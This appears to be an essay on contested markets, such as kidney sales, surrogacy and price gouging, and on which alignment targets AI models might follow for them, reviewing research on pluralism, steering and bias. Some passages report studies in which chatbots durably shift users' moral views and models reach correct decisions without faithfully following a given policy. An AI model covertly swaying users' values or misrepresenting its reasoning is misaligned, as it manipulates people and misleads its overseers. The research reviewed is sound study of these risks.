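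Satz objects to surrogacy, but not because pregnancy is by nature the wrong kind of work to sell, since soldiers also sign long contracts and athletes let team owners control their diet. She objects because surrogacy contracts reinforce women's unequal position, so her objection would weaken in a more equal society. Feminists disagree about surrogacy. Trespeuch (2026) reports that some radical feminists want it banned as a form of oppression, while others regard pregnancy as work that deserves wages and social protection. McKinnon explains in *Issues in Political Theory* that liberal feminists think a state that refuses to recognize these contracts fails to treat women as independent agents.

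Two replies apply to all of these cases. An essay on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) argues that if even one way of selling kidneys is acceptable, kidneys are the kind of thing people may sell, and critics are really objecting to how the market is arranged. In its deliberately silly example, kidneys may be sold only for $56,000 in bitcoin, on the fourth Friday of May, while both parties sing "When I'm 64". Satz could accept this, since she thinks most markets are noxious only in some circumstances. *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate* (2017) adds that critics should compare a market with the best outcome available without it. A defect in kidney sales matters less if the alternative is a waiting list on which people die.

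*Discussing Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2014) asks for a criterion to determine when weak agency or vulnerability makes a market noxious. Satz admits that she has no numerical threshold and that reasonable people will set it in different places. A developer who trained a model on her four measures would therefore still have to choose the threshold.

### Corruption of the good

Sandel's other objection would apply even if everyone were rich and well informed:

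1. Some goods have a proper way of being valued. Parents, for example, should love a child and not treat it as a product.
2. Buying and selling such a good replaces the proper way of valuing it with a worse one.

He concludes that some things should not be for sale, however fair the bargain.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies this to surrogacy. In her view, pregnancy properly leads to an emotional bond with the child, and the contract requires the surrogate to suppress any love she feels. Sandel adds that commercial surrogacy is worse than some cases of selling babies, because the parties arrange the pregnancy for money. He describes a doctor in Georgia who secretly sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. The women were already pregnant, and some had come to him for an abortion. A surrogacy broker, by contrast, advertises for women to become pregnant for money.

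Sandel sees that the first premise is vulnerable. If the proper way to value a good is whatever a society currently thinks it is, we can't use the argument to criticize a society that has started selling that good. If the proper way depends on nature's purpose, someone has to show what that purpose is, and religions and moral traditions disagree about it. He proposes reasoning by analogy instead, and revising one's first reactions along the way. For instance, comparing surrogacy with sperm sales makes him more doubtful about selling sperm.

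The law professor Kimberly Krawiec (2022), in *Markets, repugnance, and externalities*, focuses on the second premise, which she says is partly a factual claim. If legal surrogacy changes how a society regards children, the change should be visible in places that have allowed it for a generation. Critics of markets have not produced evidence of such a change. She quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's observation that people still seem to fall in love in the Netherlands and Germany, where prostitution is legal.

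Krawiec's explanation for the missing effect is that people who take part in a repugnant transaction usually reshape it to protect the value it seems to threaten. American egg donors receive thousands of dollars, but donors, clinics and would-be parents all describe the eggs as a gift, and clinic staff look down on donors who seem too interested in the money. Similarly, early critics of kidney exchange called it a hidden organ sale, and supporters won acceptance by stressing generosity and mutual help.

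Krawiec's answer works well against predictions of widespread social damage, though a lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring when few people have tried to measure such a vague effect. She replies that calling a harm too subtle to observe is in tension with calling it serious enough to justify a ban. Egg donation is an imperfect example, however. Krawiec acknowledges that describing it as a gift relies on stereotypes about generous women that are absent from the sperm trade, and Satz worries about similar stereotypes in surrogacy.

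Her survey evidence on Dutch marriages also can't refute some philosophers' view that the wrong is complete at the moment of purchase, even if the sale stays secret and changes nobody's attitudes. Satz answers this view more directly by pointing out that a religious person can buy a Bible without believing that its price expresses its worth. Sandel himself insists that even a degrading sale need not be illegal, since a ban may do more harm than the practice.

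### Payment and giving

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood does harm. He compared Britain, where people gave it, with the United States, where many sold it. His argument about supply needs two factual premises:

1. Paying some people for blood makes others less willing to give it.
2. The blood lost in this way outweighs the blood gained, in quantity or in safety.

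Paying for blood defeats its own purpose if it puts off unpaid donors and loses more blood from them than paid donors supply. The second condition matters as much as the first, because if payment put off 30 unpaid donors and attracted 50 paid ones, unpaid giving would have declined but patients would have more blood.

Later evidence goes against him, at least for small rewards. Krawiec cites a 2014 field experiment in which the economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim offered gift cards to people who came to give blood. They found no sign that the reward drove donors away, and the centres did not turn away more people as unsuitable. But a gift card is a small reward, and giving blood takes an hour. The result may not apply to large cash payments, or to kidneys, where a brother who would have donated might wait for a paid stranger instead.

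Titmuss also worried that a market in blood would erode people's sense of community. Someone who shares that worry could accept every result about supply and still prefer a system in which strangers give to one another.

### Whether repugnance can be wise

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) argues that people can sometimes know that something is wrong without being able to say why. He was writing against human cloning, but people who object to organ sales could use the same reasoning. He concedes that "revulsion is not an argument", but he thinks that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". His examples include incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, and eating human flesh. Few people could fully justify their horror at these, but he doesn't think that makes it less trustworthy. He therefore puts the whole burden of argument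 on those who dismiss a widespread repugnance.

Kass's examples of rape and murder don't support his argument. *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a set of lecture notes on his essay, remarks that the horror of these acts seems easy to explain. Both injure people who have not consented. Only cases with no such explanation can show that repugnance gives us knowledge that reason doesn't.

The history of repugnance is a more serious problem, because people once felt it about life insurance and lending at interest. Opponents of same-sex marriage used the corruption argument when they said it would damage the meaning of marriage for everyone, and many people now regard their revulsion as prejudice. Kass grants that people have calmly accepted some things they once found repugnant, though he adds that this was not always for the better. But he gives no way to tell beforehand which revulsions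 are wise, and a wise revulsion feels the same as a prejudiced one to the person who has it.

Repugnance may still usefully prompt people to look for an injury they have missed. If so, it matters how widely people share it. Kass's standard then gives less support to a ban on surrogacy than one might expect, since most people surveyed would allow surrogacy, even in countries that ban it. A language model's disapproval adds little to such evidence because the model learned it from what people wrote, and disgust can make a model's verdicts harsher without adding any information about the act.

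### Questions of fact and questions of value

One way to separate the two kinds of dispute is to ask what finding would change someone's mind. People who oppose paying kidney donors because they expect it to reduce the supply should drop that objection if a good trial shows the supply rising, but the same result wouldn't affect the objection that a kidney must never have a price.

In the American payment survey, some opponents of payment accepted it once it produced enough extra transplants, while others rejected it even when it ended the shortage. Some of the second group may have doubted the figures, but the rest disagreed about values.

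Researchers can study what a ban does to supply, safety and black markets. According to SIEPR's *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, Alvin Roth's book *Moral Economics* contrasts hired killing with drug dealing. Both carry severe penalties in the United States, but contract killings are so rare that the FBI's crime statistics don't count them separately, while more than 40 percent of federal prisoners are serving sentences for drug offences. Drug buyers want the deal and don't see themselves as victims, so they seldom have reason to call the police. Kidney patients and their paid donors are in the same position, which suggests that a ban will push some sales underground, where nobody checks the surgeon. How many it pushes underground and how many it prevents will depend on the country.

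Roth says that moral argument can't resolve such problems, but evidence alone can't either. If a ban prevented 1,000 sales and drove 100 others into unsafe clinics, a researcher could count both, but whether the ban was worthwhile would still depend on how bad each kind of sale is.

Words such as "exploitation" combine questions of fact and value. Whether sellers understood the risks and how their health and debts had changed five years later are questions of fact, while how low a price must be before the buyer takes unfair advantage of the seller is a question of value. A model that answers "Are kidney sales exploitative?" with only yes or no presents a value judgment as if it were a fact.

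### Whether models' economic reasoning leans to one side

Separating fact from value helps only if the model gets the facts right. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so in general economics, not on contested sales. The study started with 10,490 published findings about cause and effect, such as whether raising the minimum wage reduces hiring. Four language models labelled, without seeing the results, what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result agreed with one side in 878 of these, with the supporter of intervention in 507 and the supporter of markets in 371.

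Twenty models then read the background to each finding and predicted its direction. Seventeen were more accurate when the finding went the way a supporter of intervention would expect. The average gap in accuracy was 8.5 percentage points for the commercial models and 14.2 for the open ones. It was largest in healthcare, at about 20 points, and close to zero in trade. Matching the two groups of findings for topic and difficulty barely reduced it.

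The gap is weaker evidence of ideology than it looks. A model that made 100 mistakes in each group would score 80 percent on the 507 findings and 73 percent on the 371, a gap of 7 points, even though its errors favoured neither side. Lee and colleagues measured the direction of the errors separately and found only a slight tilt towards intervention in the commercial models and a larger one in the open models. Uncertain models may simply favour the answer that is more common in the literature.

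Instruction tuning may add to the problem. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the gap grew from about 10 points before instruction tuning to 20 afterwards. Newer models shifted in the opposite direction, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 3 points more accurate when the market side was right.

The pattern of mistakes matters more to a user than its cause. On the healthcare question of whether paying donors would produce more kidneys, market supporters expect that it would. If they are right, a model with the typical gap is more likely to get the question wrong, and the user will probably take its answer for a summary of the evidence. Researchers could check this by asking models to predict results like those of the gift-card experiment, but they would need studies too recent to be in the models' training data.

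### Whether "contested" already takes a side

People who believe that selling a kidney is always wrong can object to calling the sale contested, because that reduces what they see as a moral truth to one opinion among several.

Part of this objection is wrong, because calling a sale contested doesn't imply that both sides are equally right or that the law should allow it. A legislature may have good reasons to ban something that informed people still argue about.

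The definition of harm is harder to defend as neutral. It counts a lost vote or an injured bride, but it counts the degradation that Sandel and Anderson describe only if somebody can show that it injures people. Any definition has to put the burden of proof on one side. Krawiec asks opponents of a market for evidence of damage, whereas Kass asks its defenders to justify it. Putting the burden on opponents is reasonable when both parties want the deal and a mistaken ban could lead to a patient's death. It is less obviously right when the seller can't undo the sale, which is a reason to demand stronger safeguards for kidneys than for plasma.

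Calling a transaction "contested" can also favour prohibition. Same-sex marriage meets the test of persistent disagreement because many countries still refuse to recognize it, but a couple planning their wedding might reasonably resent an assistant that called it contested. A model can partly avoid this problem by saying who disagrees and about what. For example, it can tell a user that Germany forbids surrogacy, much of the United States allows it and feminists are divided over it, which is more informative than saying that surrogacy is contested.

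## What a model should aim at when people disagree

An assistant can tell a couple which countries forbid surrogacy and why feminists disagree about it. But if they have also asked for a contract, it must either write one or not. Its choice depends on its alignment target, the standard of conduct that its developers try to train it to meet. Developers could choose among at least six targets for contested transactions:

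- Local law: help with a deal if every law that applies to it allows it, and otherwise decline.
- Local majority: give the moral judgment that most people in the place hold, and help with the deals that most of them would allow.
- Demonstrated harm: object only if good evidence shows that the deal will probably injure someone, and otherwise help.
- Neutrality: describe the main positions, the reasons for them and who holds them, and give no verdict.
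- The user's values: help users act on the values they have expressed, within fixed limits set by the law and by clear harm.
- The developer's view: judge and act as the developer, after careful reflection, believes is right.

Whichever target a model follows, it should refuse to help with clearly harmful transactions, such as the sale of a kidney taken under threat.

### Law and majority opinion

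Laws are public, so users can check what a model tells them, and legislators, unlike AI companies, answer to voters. If a model follows the law, its developer also doesn't have to decide whether surrogacy is wrong. The argument for following the law is strongest for agents that act on a user's behalf. *Law-Following AI* (2025) points out that such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if people did them, and warns that lawless agents could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. A clinic that would fire an employee for buying organs illegally has no reason to tolerate the same conduct from an agent.

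However, a law on a contested transaction may have little public support. Most Germans surveyed by Roth and Wang wanted surrogacy to be legal, and about 81 percent of these supporters held their view strongly or very strongly, compared with 72 percent of opponents. People under 35 did not differ from older people, though one might expect them to if opinion had changed since the ban. Roth and Wang suggest looking for an explanation in interested groups, perhaps professional or religious ones, that can influence legislation when the public has no strong views. A model that presented the German ban as a moral verdict could be repeating the view of such a group.

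A model can obey the ban by declining to arrange an illegal deal, without taking a position on whether the deal should be illegal.

One argument for following majority opinion is that the people who live with a practice should set its standards. Another is that markets and bans both need social support to work well. But when Californians banned the sale of horse meat for human consumption, SIEPR observes, one group's repugnance restricted what another group could do. A model that followed the majority would impose such restrictions without a vote, even on practices that no legislature had banned. It would also ignore how strongly people feel. Among Americans, 87 percent of opponents of legal prostitution felt strongly about it, compared with 74 percent of supporters.

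Majority opinion also depends on the question asked. In Roth and Wang's surrogacy story, a couple hire Maria, a mother in the Philippines whose husband is out of work, because the wife's modelling career makes pregnancy inconvenient. They pay her a year's average Filipino income. Majorities in Germany and Spain would allow this, but when asked whether it was ethical, respondents gave average ratings of 45 and 46 out of 100, which the survey labelled "uncertain". A model following German opinion could therefore draft the contract, but it couldn't truthfully tell the couple that most Germans find the arrangement ethical.

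### Harm and the developer's view

A model that objects only to demonstrated harm treats users in Cairo and California alike, and it gives them a reason they can check. Its answer can change in response to new evidence but not to disgust. But researchers can demonstrate only the harms they can study. People who sell kidneys illegally have good reason to avoid researchers, so the sales most likely to go badly are also among the hardest to document. A model with this aim also ignores the objection that some things should not be for sale even if nobody gets hurt.

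Developers who train a model on their own moral view can reply that they can't avoid making a moral choice, because deciding to follow the law or the majority is also one. If they state their view openly, critics can argue with it. They may also be right when everyone around them is wrong. In colonial Pennsylvania, a model that followed law and custom would have drafted contracts for indentured servants, while a developer who had thought harder about servitude might have trained one to refuse.

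*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that any fixed moral choice "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". Developers can partly answer this by revising their rules, as OpenAI did in October 2026. They have no good answer to the complaint that nobody elected them. A Ghanaian can vote against the people who wrote her country's surrogacy law, but if she dislikes a model's answers about surrogacy, she can only try another company's model.

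### Neutrality and the user's values

Neutrality suits a question on which informed people disagree. Users may hear an argument they had missed, and no company's opinion gains influence because its product is popular. But a neutral model still has to decide whether to draft a contract for a disputed transaction. Even in conversation, somebody has to decide which positions to include and how much space to give each.

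Serving the user's values avoids that problem, because the user has usually chosen a side already. OpenAI combines fixed rules with adjustable defaults, and Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that Anthropic does too.

The main weakness of this target is that an assistant usually works for only one of the two parties to a transaction. An assistant that served the couple in the survey story perfectly could draft a contract that left Maria, the surrogate, with most of the medical and financial risk. Fixed limits would rule out coercing her but might not rule out a bad bargain. Developers could require the assistant to tell the couple when a clause leaves the surrogate unprotected.

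### Four cases

The targets are easier to compare when they all face the same requests:

- An American with kidney failure asks whether buying a kidney in Iran would be wrong, and wants help arranging it.
- A couple in Spain want a contract with a paid surrogate in California.
- An observant Muslim in Ohio asks whether to take out a mortgage that charges interest.
- The morning after a hurricane, a shopkeeper wants to raise the price of generators from $800 to $1,400.

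| Target | Kidney in Iran | Surrogacy from Spain | Mortgage | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local law | Helps only if both countries' laws allow it | Depends on whether Spain's ban applies | Helps with the application | Raises the price as far as the law allows |
| Local majority | Depends on whether American or Iranian opinion counts | Drafts the contract | Helps with the application | Probably calls the rise unfair, and helps only if most people would allow it |
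| Demonstrated harm | Helps with a well-supervised sale and objects to a dangerous one | Drafts the contract | Helps if the borrower can afford it | Raises the price unless someone will probably be injured |
| Neutrality | Explains both sides, with no rule for whether to help | Explains both sides, with no rule for whether to draft | Explains the religious debate | Explains both sides, with no rule for the price |
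| User's values | Helps if the purchase is lawful and the seller willing | Drafts if lawful | Looks for finance without interest | Asks how the owner weighs profit against goodwill, then follows the owner's choice within the law |
| Developer's view | Helps or declines, depending on the developer | Drafts or declines, depending on the developer | Probably helps | Might limit the rise to the shop's extra costs |

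The mortgage example shows that a model can meet its target and still be of little use. The loan is lawful, few people still object to interest, and a mortgage the borrower can afford harms nobody. The user probably knew all this before asking. A model that served the user's values would look for a lender that buys the house and resells it to the user at an agreed markup, which is a common way to avoid interest. It shouldn't assume that every Muslim wants this, but this user has raised the question.

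Under any of the six targets, an assistant could warn the Spanish couple that they may have trouble bringing their child home, and that warning may be the most useful help it can give. In 2020, Roth and Wang described commercial surrogacy in California as fully legal, with reliable contracts and the intended parents' names on the birth certificate. They also reported that hundreds of Spanish couples were stranded abroad, looking for a way to bring their children home. An assistant should therefore check the current Spanish rules before it drafts any clauses.

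To answer the kidney patient, an assistant would also first have to find out whether Iran allows foreign buyers and whether American law applies to a purchase abroad. After that, its answer would depend on what its developer wanted it to aim at. A developer who agreed with Satz about desperate sellers might have its model decline, while one who agreed with Reese and Pies might have it help.

Evidence of harm could support either price for the generators. At $1,400, a customer who needs power for an oxygen machine might not be able to afford a generator. At $800, the last one might go to someone who wants to keep beer cold. The assistant could suggest setting a few aside at the old price for people with medical needs, which would prevent the worst harm whichever price applies to the rest.

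#### When the model misjudges local opinion

The majority target depends most on accurate knowledge of local norms. Suppose an average of 40 percent of people across all countries would ban paid surrogacy, but 58 percent would in one country. Recent models reproduced only about half of the variation between countries in everyday manners. A model that similarly halved this country's difference from the average would estimate 49 percent. It would then draft a contract that most people there would forbid, because its nine-point error put the estimate below 50 percent.

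A neutral model with the same estimate would do less damage, because its output would describe the country as evenly divided, which is wrong but not the opposite of the truth. A worse failure would be to describe an American dispute to a user in Jordan, where people may disagree about different things.

A model that aims to match the law needs correct statutes, because it can't reliably infer them from public opinion. It also can't safely infer opinion from the law. After allowing for age, income and religion, Roth and Wang found that people were about 19 percentage points more likely to support surrogacy if their country allowed it. The gap was 17 points for prostitution and 11 for global kidney exchange. These figures are rough because they come from only four countries, but they suggest that the law can at most help a model guess which of two countries has the more permissive public.

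If a model aims to follow the user's values, flattening matters only if the model guesses those values from nationality instead of asking. Local norms matter least when a model judges deals by their harm or by its developer's view, although it still needs to know local customs to understand some deals, such as marriage payments.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want models to respect disagreement often use the classification in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which describes three ways a model can be pluralistic.

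Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant numbers of people agree with it. For a question *x*, the window is

*W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}*,

and the model's response should cover all of it.

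Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a chosen viewpoint, such as a religion, a culture or an ethical theory. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalization as steerable pluralism, since personalization steers a model to one user's values.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does:

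*probability that the model answers y = share of the population that answers y*.

In the inequality experiment, about 26 percent of respondents wanted society to prevent paid surrogacy when the buyer was richer than the surrogate. If asked whether society should prevent it, an Overton-pluralistic model would give the case for each side. A steerable model would answer as a Catholic or a libertarian might, if the user asked it to. A distributionally pluralistic model would say "yes" in about 26 of every 100 conversations, which is what a researcher simulating a survey needs.

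Suppose a couple now ask for the contract. A model must either draft it or refuse, so the Overton-pluralistic model can only add the arguments to whichever it does. The steerable model can follow the couple's values and write the draft. If the distributionally pluralistic model acted in the same proportions as it answered, it would refuse about one couple in four at random, which would be unfair because their requests were identical. Sorensen and colleagues warn that this randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They consider distributional pluralism useful for predicting actions, such as what drivers on a road will do, and steerable pluralism useful for agents that adapt to their users.

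Each kind also requires developers to decide on limits. If they define the Overton window badly, a model may give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Steering requires a list of viewpoints that users may choose. A model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it's unclear which population a general assistant should match.

#### Combining many views into one action

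Sorensen and colleagues also describe a jury, a way of testing models that could help with actions. Each juror gives every possible response a score *j*, and a formula combines the scores:

*w = (average of j^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))*.

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α grows, the lowest scores count for more, until only the unhappiest juror matters. (When α is exactly 1, a different formula applies.)

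Suppose three jurors score drafting the surrogacy contract 9, 6 and 2, and refusing 3, 4 and 6. Drafting has the higher average, 5.7 to 4.3. If only the lowest score counts, refusing wins 3 to 2. Someone still has to choose α and the jurors, so the jury doesn't settle the moral question. If the juror who gave drafting a 2 is an outsider who will never meet the couple or the surrogate, a high α lets that person veto drafting out of repugnance.

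### How well steering works

Post-training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared older models' answers to international survey questions with Americans' answers. After post-training, the distance between the two rose from 0.37 to 0.53 in one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma. Researchers have since worked more on the other two kinds of pluralism.

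One earlier system produced a range of views by using one model to merge the answers of separate models for different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to produce the range on its own.

The most detailed recent test of steering is in *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ten models to answer 500 prompts while slightly or strongly favouring or rejecting a value, such as benevolence or conformity. A judge model then placed each answer on a scale from −10 to 10 by ranking it against texts the researchers had already scored for that value.

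Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed most. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed least, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence. This resistance could be a safeguard, but it also limits how well a model can represent people who think differently. In almost every model, conformity barely changed in either direction, and most rights were easier to strengthen than to weaken.

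When the prompt set five values at once, the most strongly favoured one dominated, and the rejected ones usually weakened without reversing. Suppose a user says family matters most to her but she strongly opposes paying women to carry children. If the same pattern holds for contested sales, which nobody has tested, an assistant's advice on surrogacy would reflect the importance she places on family and play down her objection.

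Kim and colleagues also used part of an American opinion survey to build value profiles for 22 demographic groups. Three models predicted a group's most likely answer better when given its profile than when given only its name. Average accuracy rose from 51.2 to 55.7 percent for Phi-4 and by 2 to 3 points for the other two. For groups defined by religion, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5 to 57.4 percent. An assistant advising the Muslim borrower would therefore probably do better to ask what matters to him than to rely on the word "Muslim".

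A model steered to follow a policy can make the right decisions without reasoning from that policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models could follow an organization's decision policy. In one field, models made correct decisions about equally often, even though they differed greatly in how faithfully their reasoning followed the policy. A hospital could steer a model to its rules on living donors and see the right approvals in every test, yet not know whether the model had checked that each donor was free to refuse. A model that hadn't checked could then make the wrong decision about an unusual donor.

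### The influence of one model on many users

A priest who condemns surrogacy influences one congregation, and the priest in the next town may disagree. A popular model can give much the same opinion to hundreds of millions of people. Critics fear that this could prevent norms from changing, or weaken norms that protect people. Several experiments show that models can change what people think, which either outcome would require.

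Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people in Hong Kong to rate wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then tried to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for severity and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency. Both changes remained two weeks later, and ratings hardly moved after conversations with a neutral chatbot. The researchers report checks that rule out regression to the mean, which could have explained part of the change because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Participants' views on punishment changed much less consistently.

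A model can also influence people while it helps them write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found this among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested autocomplete suggestions on 2,582 people writing about topics that included the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, users' views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Even users who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, and a disclaimer did not prevent this.

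A model that gives no verdict on kidney sales could still spread a view of them through the articles it helps people write. *IssueBench* (2025) measures which side a model's writing favours by combining 3,916 kinds of writing request with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. A researcher could test for bias on paid surrogacy and kidney sales by putting them into the same requests.

#### Freezing norms

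*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model trained on the language of one period could preserve that period's values and make them harder to change. Such a model built in 1820 would probably have advised Americans against life insurance. Same-sex marriage is a more recent case. Roth notes in Next Big Idea Club's *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy* that people regarded marriage as inherently heterosexual for centuries before many countries legalized same-sex unions.

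The best evidence for freezing comes from Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built one version of GPT-4o that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two. People came to reason more like the version they talked to, and most of the effect lasted two weeks.

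The second experiment had 274 American participants, some of whom used no chatbot. Afterwards, they were asked to imagine that their local government was considering 11 policies, including legalizing and regulating prostitution, and to judge each one. Talking to the rule-based version made people more attached to rules, which made them less willing to vote for all 11 policies, although the conversations had not been about policy. The consequence-based version had no such effect. The policies had no common political direction, since they included abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues had predicted the lower support, on the theory that people who focus on rules prefer to leave things as they are.

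People could oppose these policies because they dislike change or because they think each policy breaks some moral rule. A vote on repealing legal prostitution would distinguish these explanations, since people who dislike change would oppose the repeal, while people who think selling sex breaks a rule would favour it. The estimates also rest on a statistical link between moral outlook and votes rather than a direct comparison of each group's votes. Both chatbots argued from a single principle, which ordinary assistants seldom do.

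Norms might also freeze through a feedback loop. Users tell a model what they think, developers train the next version on what users say, and users then take its agreement as independent support. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this with one model and *N* − 1 users. If λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the model's, the group settles on a false belief when

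*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The formula assumes that users never talk to one another and that the question has a correct answer. It therefore applies more directly to whether paying donors increases the supply of kidneys than to whether paying them is wrong.

Results from real conversations were mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages to ChatGPT models, from a collection of about 838,000 conversations. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend also turned downwards when new versions arrived, which fits the hypothesis, but the researchers do not know why and call the evidence early-stage. They doubt that personalization would help, because it would replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. A model that aims to serve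 its user's values has the same problem.

Some researchers want models to learn how morality changes. *ProgressGym* (2024) provides 18 models trained on text from different centuries, starting in the thirteenth, so that researchers can test methods for predicting and continuing moral progress. But Roth notes that repugnance can change quite slowly, and a developer who extended today's trends would still have to decide which of them are improvements.

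#### Weakening protections

Disapproval sometimes protects people when the law doesn't. A shopkeeper may keep prices down after a hurricane because he fears his neighbours' disapproval. Objections to life insurance helped bring about the rules that stop strangers from profiting from someone's death. If a model had persuaded everyone in 1820 that those objections were foolish, lawmakers might have had less reason to write the rules.

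There is less evidence for this danger than for freezing. The Hong Kong experiment shows that a chatbot can make people more lenient, but its designers instructed it to try. No study has followed users of ordinary assistants to see whether they become more tolerant of exploitation in contested sales. The natural developers to study would be those who train models to help with every lawful deal and never moralize.

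Protections can also fail because only some people accept them. Ao and Wu show how this could happen with AI agents, using a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In an example with invented numbers, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Some people are selfish and always cheat. Others count mutual cooperation as worth 3 extra points, but they cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 50 percent likely to do so. If fewer than half of people are like this, and nobody can tell who they are, everyone cheats.

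Suppose people can choose an agent that cannot cheat, and others can see which agent they use. Two people with such agents can cooperate safely, but selfish people can keep agents that cheat and use them against people whose agents can't. In the theory, people who earn more become more common, so cooperative people gradually become rarer and demand for the restricted agent disappears. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent can cheat, there is a stable outcome in which everyone adopts the restricted agent. These results follow from the theory's assumptions, not from observations of real people.

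In the hurricane case, a shop whose agent never raises prices could sell all its generators to a reseller whose agent has no such rule, and the neighbours would then pay $1,400 anyway. A limit of one generator per household would protect them better.

Even an accurate report of public opinion could shift a norm. Respondents in the inequality experiment overestimated opposition to the transactions by about ten points. A model that gave them the real figure might make them more tolerant, while one that repeated their overestimate might keep them stricter. Researchers could measure this by giving one group the real figure and another the overestimate, then asking both whether society should prevent the sale.
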